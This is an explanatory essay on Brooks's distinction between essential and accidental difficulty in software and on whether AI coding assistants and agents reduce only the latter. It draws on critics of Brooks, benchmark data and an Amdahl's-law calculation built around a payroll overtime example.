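# Do AI coding assistants remove only the accidental difficulty of software work?

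## Brooks's distinction and what is claimed about AI coding tools

Building software involves deciding what the program must do and what parts it will have, then expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting the result to run. In 1986 the American computer scientist Fred Brooks called the difficulty of deciding what to build "essential" and the difficulty of expressing it "accidental". He argued that the great advances in programming until then had eased only the accidental difficulty, and that for this reason no single new invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

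Since 2021, coding assistants have written a growing share of code. A coding assistant is any tool for software work built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text or code on request. Many engineers and researchers describe the change in Brooks's terms, saying that coding assistants reduce the accidental difficulty of software and leave the essential difficulty unchanged.

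### Essence and accident

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) took the terms "essence" and "accidents" from Aristotle. Essence is "the difficulties inherent in the nature of the software", and accidents are "those difficulties that today attend its production but that are not inherent". "Accidental" here is closer in meaning to "incidental" and does not imply chance or mishap.

In Brooks's view, a program is essentially a set of interlocking concepts: kinds of data, the relations among them, and the procedures that work on them. These concepts stay the same whatever the programming language. Brooks believed that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing them. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough to decide whether a given program does it. Design means choosing the program's concepts, its parts and the relations between them.

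Working out what a payroll program should do is an example of essential difficulty. Suppose a manager asks for a program that pays overtime. Anyone who works more than 40 hours in a week earns one and a half times the hourly rate for the extra hours. A worker on $20 an hour works 36 hours from Monday to Thursday and has Friday off as a paid holiday worth 8 hours, so the firm owes her for 44 hours. If holiday hours count towards the 40, she has four hours of overtime and earns 40 × $20 + 4 × $30 = $920. If only hours at work count, she has no overtime and earns 44 × $20 = $880. The manager's instruction fits both answers. It also leaves open how to pay someone who does two jobs at different rates. To settle these questions, somebody has to read the employment contract and the law, and talk to the payroll office.

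Once the firm has settled the rule, a programmer can write it in two or three lines. The code subtracts 40 from the hours that count, treats a negative result as zero, and adds half the hourly rate for each hour left over. The accidental difficulties lie in getting those lines to work. The programmer has to follow the grammar of the language and read the hours from the time clock's file. The program should also store money in whole cents, because computers usually store fractions in a form that can only approximate ten cents. A better language or machine could remove any of these difficulties, but the firm would still have to answer the question about the holiday, because the program would run without errors whether it paid $880 or $920.

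Testing can be either accidental or essential work in Brooks's terms. Running the program on a sample week to see whether it returns $920 tests how faithfully the code represents the rule, which is accidental work. Showing the payroll office a payslip for $920 and asking whether the firm really owes that sum tests the rule itself, which is essential work. The two are easy to confuse because programmers call both testing, and many coding assistants now run tests without help.

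Brooks named four properties that he thought would keep the essence hard, the first of which is complexity. A tall building repeats its floors and windows, but programmers merge similar parts into one, so a larger program has a larger number of different parts. These parts interact, and the program's complexity grows faster than its size. Brooks thought this made software unreliable, since nobody can list all the states a big program may get into. He also thought it led team members to misunderstand each other and made it slow for newcomers to learn what a departing colleague knew.

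The second is conformity. Programmers have to match tax tables, bank file formats and older systems that different people devised at different times. They can't hope to find unifying laws behind these, as physicists can behind a messy world, and no redesign of the program alone can simplify them away. The third is changeability. People keep asking for changes to successful software because users try it on cases at the edge of its original purpose and because it outlives the machine it first ran on. The overtime rule will change with the next contract. The fourth is invisibility. Software has no shape in space, so it has no equivalent of the floor plan on which a client can notice a missing door. Drawing it produces several diagrams on top of one another, showing the order of steps, the flow of data and which parts depend on which. Brooks thought that the lack of a single picture hampered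 both the individual designer and communication between designers.

### The prediction of 1986

Brooks judged that three earlier advances had done the most for programmers, and that each had removed an accidental difficulty. High-level languages let people write in terms of quantities and operations instead of the machine's registers and branches. He reported that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing let many people use one computer interactively. Before it, programmers handed in a job and lost their train of thought while waiting for the result. Unified programming environments, of which Unix and Interlisp were the first in wide use, supplied common libraries and file formats so that one program could easily feed its output to another.

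Brooks saw natural limits to how much programming languages, faster responses and programming environments could help. A language can at most supply all the concepts the programmer already thinks in. Faster responses stop helping once the delay drops below about a tenth of a second, because people no longer notice it. Tool builders had tackled the biggest problems with programming environments first, so he expected later improvements to help less.

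Brooks saw "no single development, in either technology or management technique" that by itself promised a tenfold improvement within a decade in productivity, in reliability or in simplicity. He did expect a disciplined effort to spread and exploit many innovations together to achieve that improvement. He doubted that a single development could do so because he thought conceptual work already took up most of programmers' time, and removing all accidental work gives a tenfold gain only if that work fills more than nine-tenths of the total. He offered this belief about programmers' time as a judgment, without measurements. In 1995 he answered some of the essay's critics.

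Brooks examined artificial intelligence as one of the candidates and rejected it. Following the computer scientist David Parnas, he distinguished two meanings of the term. The broad one covers any use of computers for problems that formerly required human intelligence. Brooks found no common set of techniques in that work that would carry over to programming. Speech recognition, for instance, would change little, because the hard part of software is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

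The narrow meaning covered expert systems, programs that store rules from human specialists and draw conclusions from them. Brooks was more optimistic about these. He imagined an adviser that would suggest possible causes of a fault, at first like a pilot's checklist and later with more and more knowledge of the particular program. He thought such systems would help most by giving inexperienced programmers access to the experience of the best ones, and he considered the gap between best and average practice very wide. The obstacle was finding experts who could explain what they do.

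The 1986 idea closest to today's tools was automatic programming, which meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. People had been waiting for it for almost 40 years. Parnas held that the phrase had only ever meant programming in a higher-level language than the ones then available, and that in most cases the user still had to specify the method of solution. Brooks granted some exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting routines or solve differential equations. In those fields, a few parameters describe the problem, many methods of solution are known, and analysts have worked out explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard even to imagine how the technique could extend to ordinary software.

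Coding assistants now accept plain-language descriptions of ordinary programs and return code that works, so Brooks's essay is out of date on that point. This does not settle its main premise, because a generator needs a specification, and Brooks held that the hardest part of the whole task is arriving at a complete and consistent one. He made the same point about mathematical proofs that a program is correct, since even a perfect proof shows only that the program meets its specification.

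He did name some measures that he believed attacked the essence. The most radical was to buy software instead of building it, which he illustrated with payroll. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer felt able to spend another $250,000 on a customised payroll program. Buyers of $50,000 office machines in the 1980s could not, so they adapted their payroll procedures to the packages on sale. In the overtime example, this would mean accepting the package's rule on holidays instead of working out their own.

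Another measure was rapid prototyping, in which developers build a rough version that handles the ordinary cases and ignores errors and exceptions, so that the client can try it. Brooks rated this highly because, as he put it, clients do not know what they want, and he thought they could not completely specify a modern product before using some versions of it. He also recommended growing a system gradually from a skeleton that runs from the start, and putting as much effort into training great designers as companies put into training managers. Prototyping does not fit neatly into the division between essential and accidental difficulty, because a prototype consists of code. A tool that only makes code faster to write also makes prototypes faster to build, and so may help people find out what they want.

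### From autocomplete to agents

Software that completes a programmer's typing is older than language models. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) begins its history in 1996 with Microsoft's IntelliSense, which analysed the program on the screen and suggested names that would fit at the cursor, but could not compose code. Around 2018, Tabnine added statistics from publicly available code. The larger step came in July 2021, when OpenAI published Codex, a version of its GPT-3 language model further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Given a short description in English, Codex wrote a correct function at the first attempt for 28.8% of 164 small test problems. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, built its Copilot assistant on Codex and made it generally available in June 2022.

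From late 2022, developers could ask ChatGPT for code in conversation. Editors such as Cursor then gave the model access to a whole project, so it could propose changes to several files at once. The developer still read each proposal and decided whether to accept it.

Coding agents such as Devin, SWE-agent and Claude Code followed in 2024 and 2025. A coding agent plans, edits files, runs programs and corrects its own work over many steps with little human input. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The developer states a goal in plain language. The software around the model then collects the relevant files, since a large project exceeds what the model can read at once, and passes them to the model with the request. The model draws up a plan and issues commands, such as to change a file or install a component,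 and the software carries them out. The software then builds the program, runs the tests and sends any error messages back to the model, which revises the code and tries again.

When it finishes, the agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that others review before merging. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete up to agents that start maintenance jobs on their own, defined by what the human still approves. A developer using autocomplete approves every suggestion, while one using an autonomous agent approves only the finished result. The levels describe ways of using a tool more than kinds of tool, and the same agent may work under close supervision at one time and unattended at another.

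Progress on checkable tasks has been fast. In one widely used benchmark, models must resolve real problem reports from 12 Python projects. According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), the success rate of the leading models rose from under 5% at the benchmark's launch to nearly 80% by early 2026. By then a lead agent in Claude Code could also divide a job among several others working in parallel, as *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) explains. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model can create a website, check that the site's features work, and install, test and troubleshoot software by itself.

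Agents have also become an ordinary part of development. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. These figures come from GitHub's annual report, as cited in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). They cover only agents that GitHub could detect, so the true share may be higher. But they count first drafts rather than lines of code, and an agent's draft goes through the same review as any other change before it enters a project.

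METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of tasks for AI agents by how long skilled people need to do them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November 2026 update that the newest models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers measurements up to mid-2026, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score the results. METR notes there that most real jobs are messier.

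The November update added some tasks that were more open-ended. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a test means deciding what to build, so the result bears on essential difficulty, though an exercise in AI research differs from building ordinary software such as a payroll system.

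### The claim about AI and what it predicts

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) make the claim explicitly in *The Specification Paradox*. They argue that coding assistants reduce the effort of implementation but leave the essential difficulty, which comes from the problem's constraints, requirements and shifting aims. Human effort therefore moves towards understanding the problem, specifying what the program should do and checking what the tool produces. The paradox they derive from this is that as AI becomes more capable of generating software, more depends on people providing correct and complete specifications. An experienced developer who meets a contradictory requirement will often stop and ask about it. An AI system, in their account, may instead turn the flawed requirement into plausible code. It would choose $880 or $920 for the holiday week without telling anyone that there had been a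 choice.

Others draw the line in much the same place. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) counts boilerplate (the standard code that nearly every program of a given type needs), translation between languages, documentation and some debugging as accidental work that AI can take over. It counts understanding users' needs, negotiating trade-offs, choosing abstractions, securing systems and maintaining them over the years as essential. Liffen and Holleran give a popular version of the distinction in *Beyond code generation* (2026), a post on the blog of GitHub, which sells Copilot: "Writing code got faster. The work around it didn't."

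One claim is that AI reduces accidental difficulty, and another is that essential difficulty stays. Either could be true without the other. The second must be made more precise before anyone can test it. In one sense it is true almost by definition, since the question about holiday hours exists no matter who answers it. In a stronger sense, it means that *people* still have to specify and design the software, and that AI neither reduces that effort nor improves the result. Sirqueira and Faciroli clearly intend the stronger sense, because their paradox concerns specifications that humans write.

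| Where to look | If accidental difficulty falls | If essential difficulty stays |
|---|---|---|
| Timed trials | Developers with AI finish well-specified tasks sooner | The advantage shrinks when a task leaves requirements open or turns on knowledge of a large existing system |
| Records of working time | Hours spent writing and debugging code fall | Hours spent on requirements, design and checking the concept hold steady, so their share of the day rises |
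| Tests of agents | Agents complete more and more tasks that come with a full specification | Success drops when the specification omits something that matters, and better models do not close the gap |
| Finished software | The volume of code rises | Useful releases rise much less than the volume of code |

If both claims hold, the fraction of total working time spent on accidental difficulty limits how much AI can speed up the whole job.

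The first claim would be doubtful if developers took as long with AI as without it on routine, fully specified tasks. That could happen even if the tool writes code in seconds, because finding and fixing its coding errors is also accidental work. A trial therefore has to measure how long developers take to reach a correct result.

Strong evidence against the second claim would be an agent that received the manager's sentence about overtime, noticed that it did not cover paid holidays, asked the right person, and came back with a rule that the payroll office accepted, all with less human time than the same work takes today. People might also settle their requirements sooner merely because an agent can build three versions of the program in an afternoon for them to try. This weaker result is easier to imagine, but it is harder to classify because the agent would have done only the coding, yet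 the time spent on specification would also have fallen.

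## Arguments over whether the distinction holds

The claim that AI coding assistants remove only accidental difficulty assumes that people can tell essential difficulty from accidental difficulty, and that what counts as essential with today's tools will still do so with better ones. Critics have disputed both assumptions since the late 1980s. Most of them wrote before coding assistants existed, but their objections affect what the claim can mean.

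In the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1995) told his early critics that his argument depended on how much effort goes into working out the concepts and how much into representing them accurately, which he considered a question of fact. Testing and fixing errors belong partly to each. Brooks invited others to correct his estimate by measurement, but his critics mostly questioned whether there are two definite quantities to measure in the first place.

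### The essay moved to 1952

Brooks considered the computer scientist David Harel his most careful critic. In the 1992 paper "Biting the Silver Bullet", Harel asked readers to imagine that Brooks's essay had appeared in 1952. As Brooks reports the argument, programmers then worked alone on programs of 100 to 200 lines by modern measure, and with the methods they had, they found these as hard as later programmers found large systems. An essayist in 1952 could have called the remaining difficulty essential, yet programmers' results on such programs improved about tenfold over the next 25 years. Harel concluded that nobody should try to separate essence from accident.

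Brooks replied that his essay had begun by granting that accidental difficulties dominated programming in the 1950s. He said he could hardly imagine anyone in 1952 asserting the opposite. He also rejected Harel's history, pointing out that in 1952 a Univac computer was processing the American census with a complex program written by about eight programmers, and that by 1956 one General Electric plant ran a payroll system that took up more than 80,000 words of memory.

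The historical correction undermines Harel's example but does not refute his reasoning. The other reply assumes that programmers can tell, while still using their current tools, which of their difficulties a better tool would remove. There is some reason to doubt this. In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, the software engineer Luu (2020) recalls colleagues in this century who thought that assembly language, in which a programmer writes out the machine's individual instructions, was about as productive as any high-level language.

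Harel also objected to the ten-year limit. Brooks answered that nobody predicts well beyond a decade and that the inventors of supposed silver bullets had promised quick results. He added that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". Those 40 years ended in 2026, so comparing programming in 1986 with programming now cannot refute his prediction. A tenfold gain since 2021 from coding assistants alone would at least show that a single development can produce the tenfold gain within a decade that he thought none could promise.

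The two men disagreed less about remedies, and neither thought conceptual work was beyond the help of tools. Harel offered a modelling method of his own, and Brooks accepted that modelling "does address the essence". Harel (2001), in *From Play-In Scenarios to Code*, later proposed a scheme that captures requirements in a user-friendly way, builds a full model of the system from them, and proceeds to the final code, with repeated checks of the system against the requirements.

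### Letting someone else do the conceptual work

In *What if there's a Silver Bullet... And the Competition Gets it First?*, Cox, who created the programming language Objective-C, compared programmers to the gunsmiths of colonial America, who filed every screw by hand to fit one gun. Interchangeable parts ended that craft, and Cox expected a market in standard software components to replace hand-written code in the same way, so that people could assemble programs much as plumbers assemble parts from a supplier. He called this a cultural change rather than an invention. His company sold such components, but found it hard to design ones that were both useful and reusable and to sell them to programmers who preferred to write their own.

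Brooks welcomed Cox's proposal as an attack on the essential difficulties of software, but thought Cox had misread him on two points. Cox took him to blame the difficulties on a deficiency in how programmers work, whereas Brooks held that they are inherent in the functions people want to build "at any time, by any method". Cox also took him to mean that the essential difficulties were hopeless, which Brooks had never intended. Brooks was less sure about the economics of reuse. He estimated that a reusable component takes three times the effort of a single-use one, and some libraries already had more than 3,000 parts for programmers to learn.

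When a firm buys a payroll component, the vendor's designers have already decided how to handle holiday hours for all their customers. The program is as conceptually complex as before, but the firm does less of the thinking. So Brooks already allowed that a team's essential work can shrink when somebody else does it. A language model that proposes a sound design would relieve the team in the same way. However, other customers have usually already tried a commercial component, while a newly generated design is untested and somebody has to check it.

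### Where the line runs

Moseley and Marks (2006), in *Out of the Tar Pit*, accept Brooks's distinction but deny that most of the remaining difficulty is essential. They define essential complexity differently, as what is inherent in the problem "as seen by the users". They class everything developers would not have to deal with in an ideal world as accidental, including complexity that comes from the need for speed or from poor languages and infrastructure.

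Suppose the payroll program stores a running total of each worker's pay for the year so that payslips print quickly. It could calculate the total from the hours and rates each time, but a stored total must be corrected whenever someone amends an old timesheet. The payroll office didn't ask for a stored total, so Moseley and Marks would call this difficulty accidental. Brooks counted data sets, the relations among them and algorithms as part of the essence of software, so for him the decision to store the total is essential design work. Moseley and Marks propose to remove much of this complexity with functional programming, which builds programs from functions whose results depend only on their inputs, and with the relational model, which organises data as tables.

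By 1995 Brooks had conceded part of the point, writing that not all complexity is inevitable and that much of it comes from a program's own data structures and algorithms instead of the outside world. He quoted Lars Sodahl, a management consultant who thought most of the complexity in systems work was a symptom of badly run organisations. Sodahl thought programs that reproduce this complexity "conserve the mess".

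These differences matter for any test of AI. If a coding assistant advises against storing the total, Moseley and Marks would say that it has removed accidental difficulty. Brooks would say that it has done some design, which he counts as essential. The claim that AI leaves the essence alone is therefore easier to defend with Moseley and Marks's narrower definition of essence, and people who disagree about AI may only be using different definitions. Seemann (2020), in *How does software development relate to reality?*, rejects the whole division into essential and accidental complexity. He writes it as c = E + a, where c is total complexity, a is the accidental part, and E is the essential part, capitalized to mark it as a constant that no tool can change.

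### Luu's case against the distinction

Luu makes the fullest case against a fixed boundary between accidental and essential difficulty. He argues that Brooks treated the difficulty of working with the building blocks programmers used in 1986 as permanent. An assembly programmer in 1955 would have had no better grounds than Brooks for thinking his own way of working fundamental.

Luu reviews the tools that Brooks thought exhausted or unpromising. Brooks expected little more from programming languages shortly before scripting languages spread, and before languages that manage memory automatically took over most programming. He also expected faster hardware to do little for programmers. Luu's example for version control, the software that records and combines different people's changes, is Windows 2000. Microsoft's tools could not keep parallel versions of the code, so developers copied the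 whole source tree and merged the copies by hand. As a result, a team of about 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers could combine only about 100 changes on a good day. Luu judges that, more than a decade after Brooks wrote, better tools and faster testing could still have made this work at least ten times quicker.

Luu bases much of his argument on two tasks from his own job. In one, he had to collect a large volume of logs, which are records of program activity, and sort the entries into types. He wrote a script to copy the files over many connections at once and a program to parse them, using an existing library for recognising patterns in text. In 1986, the copying script alone would have taken him more than ten times as long. Yet almost all the remaining work was still accidental. With a more uniform log format, he would have needed no parsing code, and if the data had already been in the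 company's measurement system, the task would have been trivial.

In the other task, Luu queried around 100 petabytes of data on how efficiently his company's software used its machines. A query needed roughly a year of processor time but finished in minutes because many processors shared the work. Luu calculates that in 1986 a five-minute query would have required about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, of which only 27 were made, according to a source he cites. Drawing the charts would have taken at least a hundred times as long as it does now. Even with modern tools, he puts the essential part at no more than 1% of the complexity he faced, and at zero for some queries, which were necessary only because of an arbitrary quirk of the system.

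His more general objection is that nobody in 1986 would have proposed this query. Brooks set his limit by looking at the tasks programmers do and asking how much of the time a tool could save. That calculation leaves out tasks with so much accidental difficulty that nobody attempts them. To know the true limit, Brooks would have had to foresee what programmers would do with computers many orders of magnitude more powerful.

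Luu also uses Brooks's advice on reuse to challenge the distinction. Brooks said that buying a component reduces essential difficulty and that most of the gains from programming languages were over. But a programmer may buy a library for matching text patterns, download one for free, or find one built into the language. Luu sees no principled reason why the same library should reduce essential difficulty when it is bought and accidental difficulty when it comes with the language.

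### What a defender of Brooks can answer

Luu's comparisons cover 34 years and many inventions together, while Brooks made his prediction about one invention in one decade. The later history fits that prediction fairly well. Orosz (2026), in *Revisiting “No Silver Bullets” in the age of AI*, estimates that software teams now release small changes perhaps 10 to 100 times faster, thanks to version control, automated building and testing, and the ability to reverse a bad change. But he struggles to name any one approach that by itself made development ten times simpler or more productive. Luu anticipated this reply and answers that nobody has defined a "single" improvement, and that if two together give a tenfold gain, programmers will simply use both. AI is also hard to count as a single improvement, since a coding agent combines a language model with version control, test programs and decades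 of shared libraries.

Another possible reply is that Luu's examples are too small. *No AI Silver Bullet* cites Brooks's phrase "abstract conceptual structures of great complexity", which hardly describes one engineer's query of existing data. The objection to the examples is fair, but it also narrows Brooks's argument, because programmers spend much of their time on small jobs. Luu says that accidental complexity completely dominated every non-trivial problem he has worked on, though this is one engineer's judgment, as Brooks's was.

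A moving boundary is a weaker objection to Brooks's distinction than it seems, because he defined accidents as the difficulties that attend production "today" and expected them to disappear as tools improved. To refute him on this point, a critic would have to show that a difficulty he classed as essential had disappeared. The holiday question is as open with modern tools as it was with those of 1986. Even if no sharp line exists, some difficulties can be clearly essential and others clearly accidental, which may be enough to sort many of the decisions in a project.

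Luu's point about unattempted tasks still holds despite these replies. The payroll manager might wonder whether a new shift pattern has raised overtime, but a programmer would need three weeks to find out. The answer is worth only a few hundred dollars, so nobody starts. If an agent can produce the analysis in an afternoon, the firm gains something that nobody could have predicted from earlier records of working time. Brooks's calculation limits how much faster a given set of tasks can become, but it cannot be used to estimate how many new tasks become worth doing. Orosz's account suggests that ambitions grow too. He observes that complex, polished software often still takes years, and he cites the game Grand Theft Auto VI, with at least six years of development, as a sign that people set harder goals when they have better tools.

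### The theory in the builders' minds

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur divided the work differently. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up while they work, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the real world each piece of code deals with and why the code is the way it is. They can also see how a requested change resembles what the program already does.

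Naur's main evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group had written it, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code, extensive notes on the design and access to the first group for advice. Several times they proposed additions that would have worked but would have destroyed the design's simplicity by ignoring facilities it already had. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later programmers took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible but no longer served any purpose because of all the additions.

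Naur concluded from such cases that a program is alive while a team that holds its theory remains in charge of it, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes apparent when someone requests a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He held that no new team could restore the theory from documents alone, and he advised starting again rather than reviving a dead program.

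On Naur's view, a developer who accepts an agent's code without understanding it may have a working program that nobody has ever had a theory of. Suppose an agent writes the overtime rule and the firm later adds night rates. The developer may not know that another part of the program assumes a single hourly rate, even if the specification was complete and the code passed every test. Saving accidental work can then create conceptual work later, because somebody has to reconstruct the design before changing it. A developer can build the theory by discussing the design with the agent and reading its code, but this uses up some of the time saved.

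Naur's view implies that the agent could not hold the theory instead, since he thought that a theory was "inextricably bound to human beings". He argued that a programmer has to recognise similarities between situations in the world, and that nobody can write down the criteria for these, just as nobody can for the likeness between two faces or two tunes. Computers now recognise faces and tunes by learning from examples, without anyone having written down the criteria. So his premise that the criteria cannot be written down may be true and still give no reason to think that a machine cannot hold a theory.

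Ryle's standard also concerns performance, so the question is partly testable. An agent would meet the standard by explaining a design, defending it under questioning and making changes that fit it. High scores on repairs to real projects are some evidence, but the benchmarks judge repairs by running tests. Naur stressed that programmers can usually make the same change in many ways that all produce the correct outward behaviour, but that only some of them suit the program's structure. A better test would have an agent maintain a program for years, starting from the files each time, to see whether the program's structure decayed as the compiler's did. If the structure stayed sound, Naur would have been wrong that nobody can recover a theory from the text.

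### The dispute about AI

Bennett (2026), in *Let's talk about LLMs*, applies Brooks's argument to large language models. He says the case against a tenfold gain rests on two factual premises, that the distinction is real and that accidental difficulty makes up less than nine-tenths of the remaining work. He thinks most programmers accept the distinction at least implicitly, and he suspects the accidental share is far below nine-tenths. In his own work on web applications, he spends most of his time finding out what people want, drafting specifications, dividing up the work, and testing and reviewing the results, none of which faster code generation speeds up. He also cites industry reports on software delivery from DORA and CircleCI.

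The conclusion about AI also needs the premise that language models reduce only accidental difficulty. Bennett recognises this when he limits his claim to tools that "solely or primarily" attack accidental difficulty. He supports the premise by observing that advocates mostly praise how fast models generate code, and that using them well takes considerable skill in specification and design. This was a reasonable observation in April 2026, but it describes how people used the tools then. Brooks's arithmetic can't show what a model can do, so Bennett goes too far when he says that accepting Brooks commits him "on theoretical grounds" to ruling out a tenfold gain from language models.

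Lee (2025), in *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding*, comes close to reversing the usual claim. He points out that coding assistants produce the same kind of source code as programmers, so the finished program contains no less accidental complexity. He doubts that having to manage prompts adds more, since developers can still read and edit the generated code. He thinks the clearer benefit is that developers discover the essential complexity sooner. They describe what they want, run the result, find that it does the wrong thing and realise what they had failed to explain. A client who once waited two weeks for a prototype can also react much sooner.

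This is one of Brooks's own remedies, but it now takes less work. Lee argues for it from experience and reasoning, without measurements. It works only if somebody notices the mistake, which is hard when a payslip for $920 looks as plausible as one for $880. A quick prototype will expose the holiday question if the payroll office tries a week with a holiday. Otherwise, the wrong rule may go into use sooner.

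Segal, in *Frederick Brooks*, takes the opposite view from Bennett. He holds that Brooks was right for forty years, until Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code appeared. Segal says Brooks put the essential share at two-thirds in 1986. That figure is not in Brooks's essay, but Segal's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a large essential share no longer prevents a large gain if an agent also reduces the conceptual work. McKinney makes a weaker claim in O'Reilly's *The mythical agent month*, that agents are probably the most powerful tool yet against accidental complexity.

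Brooks's own writings can be used to strengthen Segal's case. Brooks hoped that expert systems would spread the experience of the best programmers. *The Mythical Man-Month* also includes a study, which Bennett quotes, of one group of experienced programmers in which the best were on average ten times as productive as the worst. If a model could bring everyone to the level of the best, the weakest programmers might become nearly ten times as productive, even though the problems they solve would not change. The average gain would be smaller, because the figure compares the two extremes. Differences in design skill may account for part of the tenfold gap, so the model would have to match the best programmers at design as well as at writing code.

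*Agentic Software* (2026) argues that large projects are difficult because the number of ways their parts can interact outgrows people's roughly constant capacity to reason about them. If each pair of n parts either interacts or does not, there are 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 possible patterns. Ten parts form 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns. On this view, a machine might handle larger systems than people can if it could consider more of a program at once.

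The same formula shows why capacity alone would not be enough. An eleventh part multiplies the number of patterns by 1,024, so a reasoner able to examine a thousand times as many patterns could add only about one part. People build programs with thousands of parts by choosing designs in which most parts never interact. To overcome the barrier, an agent would have to choose such designs at least as well as people do. Bennett and Segal's underlying disagreement is over whether agents can do this conceptual work.

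### Inherent in the problem, or possible only for people

Much of the debate conflates two meanings of "essential". A task may be essential because the problem requires it, whatever tools are used, or because only a human can do it. Payroll arithmetic is essential only in the first sense. Paying 5,000 workers by the hour requires multiplying hours by rates in any programming language, but computers have done that multiplication for decades.

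Brooks meant that the essential difficulties were inherent in what people want to build, so they would exist whatever method was used. His main reasons are the arbitrary rules that programs must follow and the changes that users keep requesting. He gives much weaker reasons to believe that only people can deal with these difficulties, mainly his doubts about the AI and automatic programming of his time. Sirqueira and Faciroli shift between the two claims when they trace essential complexity to the problem itself and also describe requirements and architecture as largely dependent on human expertise. That dependence may be real, but it needs separate evidence.

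Brooks's limit applies to tools that speed up the expression of a design in code. If the conceptual work takes a team 20 days, faster coding cannot bring the project below 20 days, but a system that does the conceptual work itself can. For example, if an agent found the overtime rule in the employment contract or the law, and the payroll office approved it, the question about holidays would still be essential, but people would spend minutes on it instead of days.

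Other decisions would remain with people because nobody has given an agent the authority to make them. If neither the contract nor the law settles the holiday question, the firm has to choose. The choice might take the manager one minute once the agent has explained the options and their cost, or weeks if the manager first has to reach an agreement with a trade union.

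## How much a faster coding step can speed up the whole job

By speeding up coding, an AI assistant can save at most the time people used to spend on it. Brooks based his argument against a tenfold gain on this limit, and the same arithmetic now appears in many discussions of AI.

### The limit

Brooks wrote the time a task takes as a sum over its component activities. Each activity contributes the number of times it occurs multiplied by how long it takes each time. To get from this equation to a limit, sort the activities into accidental and conceptual ones. Let a be the accidental share, the fraction of total working time that accidental difficulty takes up before AI arrives. If a tool makes that part s times as fast and changes nothing else, the job takes (1 − a) + a/s of its old time. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

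1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Suppose the payroll program takes 20 working days, ten for settling the rules and the design and ten for writing and debugging the code, so that a = 0.5. A tool that makes coding ten times as fast cuts the coding to one day, so the project takes 11 days and goes 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would still take ten days, which is twice as fast.

| Accidental share before AI | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
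|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| One-half | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

The bottom right-hand cell shows the case in Brooks's nine-tenths argument. The whole job can become ten times as fast only if accidental work makes up at least nine-tenths of it. At exactly nine-tenths, coding would have to take no time, and at 95% it would have to become 19 times as fast.

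Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used a version of it in 1967 to show how little it helps to add processors when part of a computation must run in sequence. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) report "an Amdahl's Law effect" at Microsoft, where even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity brings only modest gains across the whole development process. They present this as an observation from inside the company and give no figure for a.

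The returns on better coding tools also shrink quickly. In the 20-day project, the tenfold speedup saves nine days and leaves only one day of coding for later improvements to save. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which concerns AI in chip design, works through a case with a = 0.2, where a 20-fold speedup gives a gain of 1.235 and an infinite one gives 1.25. The paper adds that a team can shorten a project without reducing the total work by generating and checking designs at the same time. For example, a developer can settle the next payroll rule while an agent codes the previous one. Brooks's equation adds up working time, so it does not capture these savings in calendar time.

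### Extra checking and faster conceptual work

AI also creates work. Somebody has to write the request, read the code that comes back and correct it. Let v be this added time as a fraction of the original total. The gain becomes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s + v).

Two extra days of checking in the 20-day project (v = 0.1) lower the gain from 1.8 to 1.5. Nine extra days (v = 0.45) cancel it, because ten days of conceptual work, one of coding and nine of checking add up to the original 20. In general, the gain disappears when v equals a(1 − 1/s), the share of the original time that the tool saved. v includes only additional checking, because programmers already reviewed and tested each other's code before AI.

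*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) compares several studies of coding assistants and suggests that gains appear where checking takes little effort and losses where it takes a lot, which fits this formula. Engineers' own accounts also point to a positive v. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) sent professional engineers two questionnaires, in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both. Of the participants, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted modestly from creating code towards verifying it. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting AI output. They asked only whether people spent more or less time on each task, so we can't calculate v from the answers, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

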